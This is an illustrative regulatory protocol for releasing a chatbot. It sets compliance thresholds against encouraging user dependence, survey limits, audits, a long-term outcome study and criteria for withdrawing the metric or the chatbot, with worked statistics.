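All the numbers in this protocol are illustrative. The release test requires at least 962 compliant conversations out of 1,000, because the 95% confidence interval for the compliance rate is then entirely above 95%. A chatbot with a true compliance rate of 97% would pass about 94% of the time, and one with a true rate of 95% would pass about 5% of the time.

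The limit for dependence is 8% of users, which was the share on the company's earlier version. Like the original 20% for the ADR, it describes what was normal, not what is safe. With 2,000 users, a result is clearly below the limit at 6.8% or less and clearly above it at 9.3% or more.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Release test | An outside body runs 1,000 new simulated conversations. At least 962 must comply with the rules against encouraging dependence, and at least 90% of replies to distressed users must be supportive. The body also records the score with filters off. |
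| First release | A pass allows 100,000 adult users. The company may not advertise it as proof of safety. |
| Three-month check | The body surveys 2,000 users. If 6.8% or fewer score 3 or more on the dependence questionnaire, the company may expand. If 9.3% or more do, it must stop adding users and change the chatbot. In between, the body surveys more users. |
| Audit rate | Every new model, and a random 40% of smaller updates that pass, go through a three-month randomised experiment with about 1,055 users on each version. The body also tests the public chatbot twice a year without notice. |
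| Outcome study | The company arranges funding, record links and a comparison group before release. It enrols 30,000 users and 30,000 similar non-users within six months. |
| Study deadline | One-year results are due 20 months after release, and three-year results 48 months after release. If either is late, permission to add users lapses until the results arrive. |
| Review | The regulator reviews the metric and its thresholds every year and may raise, lower or retire them. |
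| Withdrawing the metric | The regulator stops relying on the release test if two audits in a row find that the score rose but dependence did not fall, or if the chatbot does at least three points better on old test conversations than on new ones. It stops relying on the questionnaire if the study rules out a risk of harm 1.5 times as high among dependent users. |
| Withdrawing the chatbot | The company must suspend the chatbot if harm is at least one percentage point more common among users than in the comparison group and chance is an unlikely explanation. An independent safety board can stop it sooner. |

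The study is just large enough to support retiring the questionnaire if dependence does not predict harm. If 11,200 users remained after three years, 8% of them were dependent and the risk of harm was 4% with or without dependence, the 95% interval for the relative risk would run from about 0.7 to 1.4. The regulator could then rule out a relative risk of 1.5 and retire the questionnaire. With half as many users, the interval would extend to about 1.6, and the regulator would have to keep relying on the questionnaire even though it might not predict harm.
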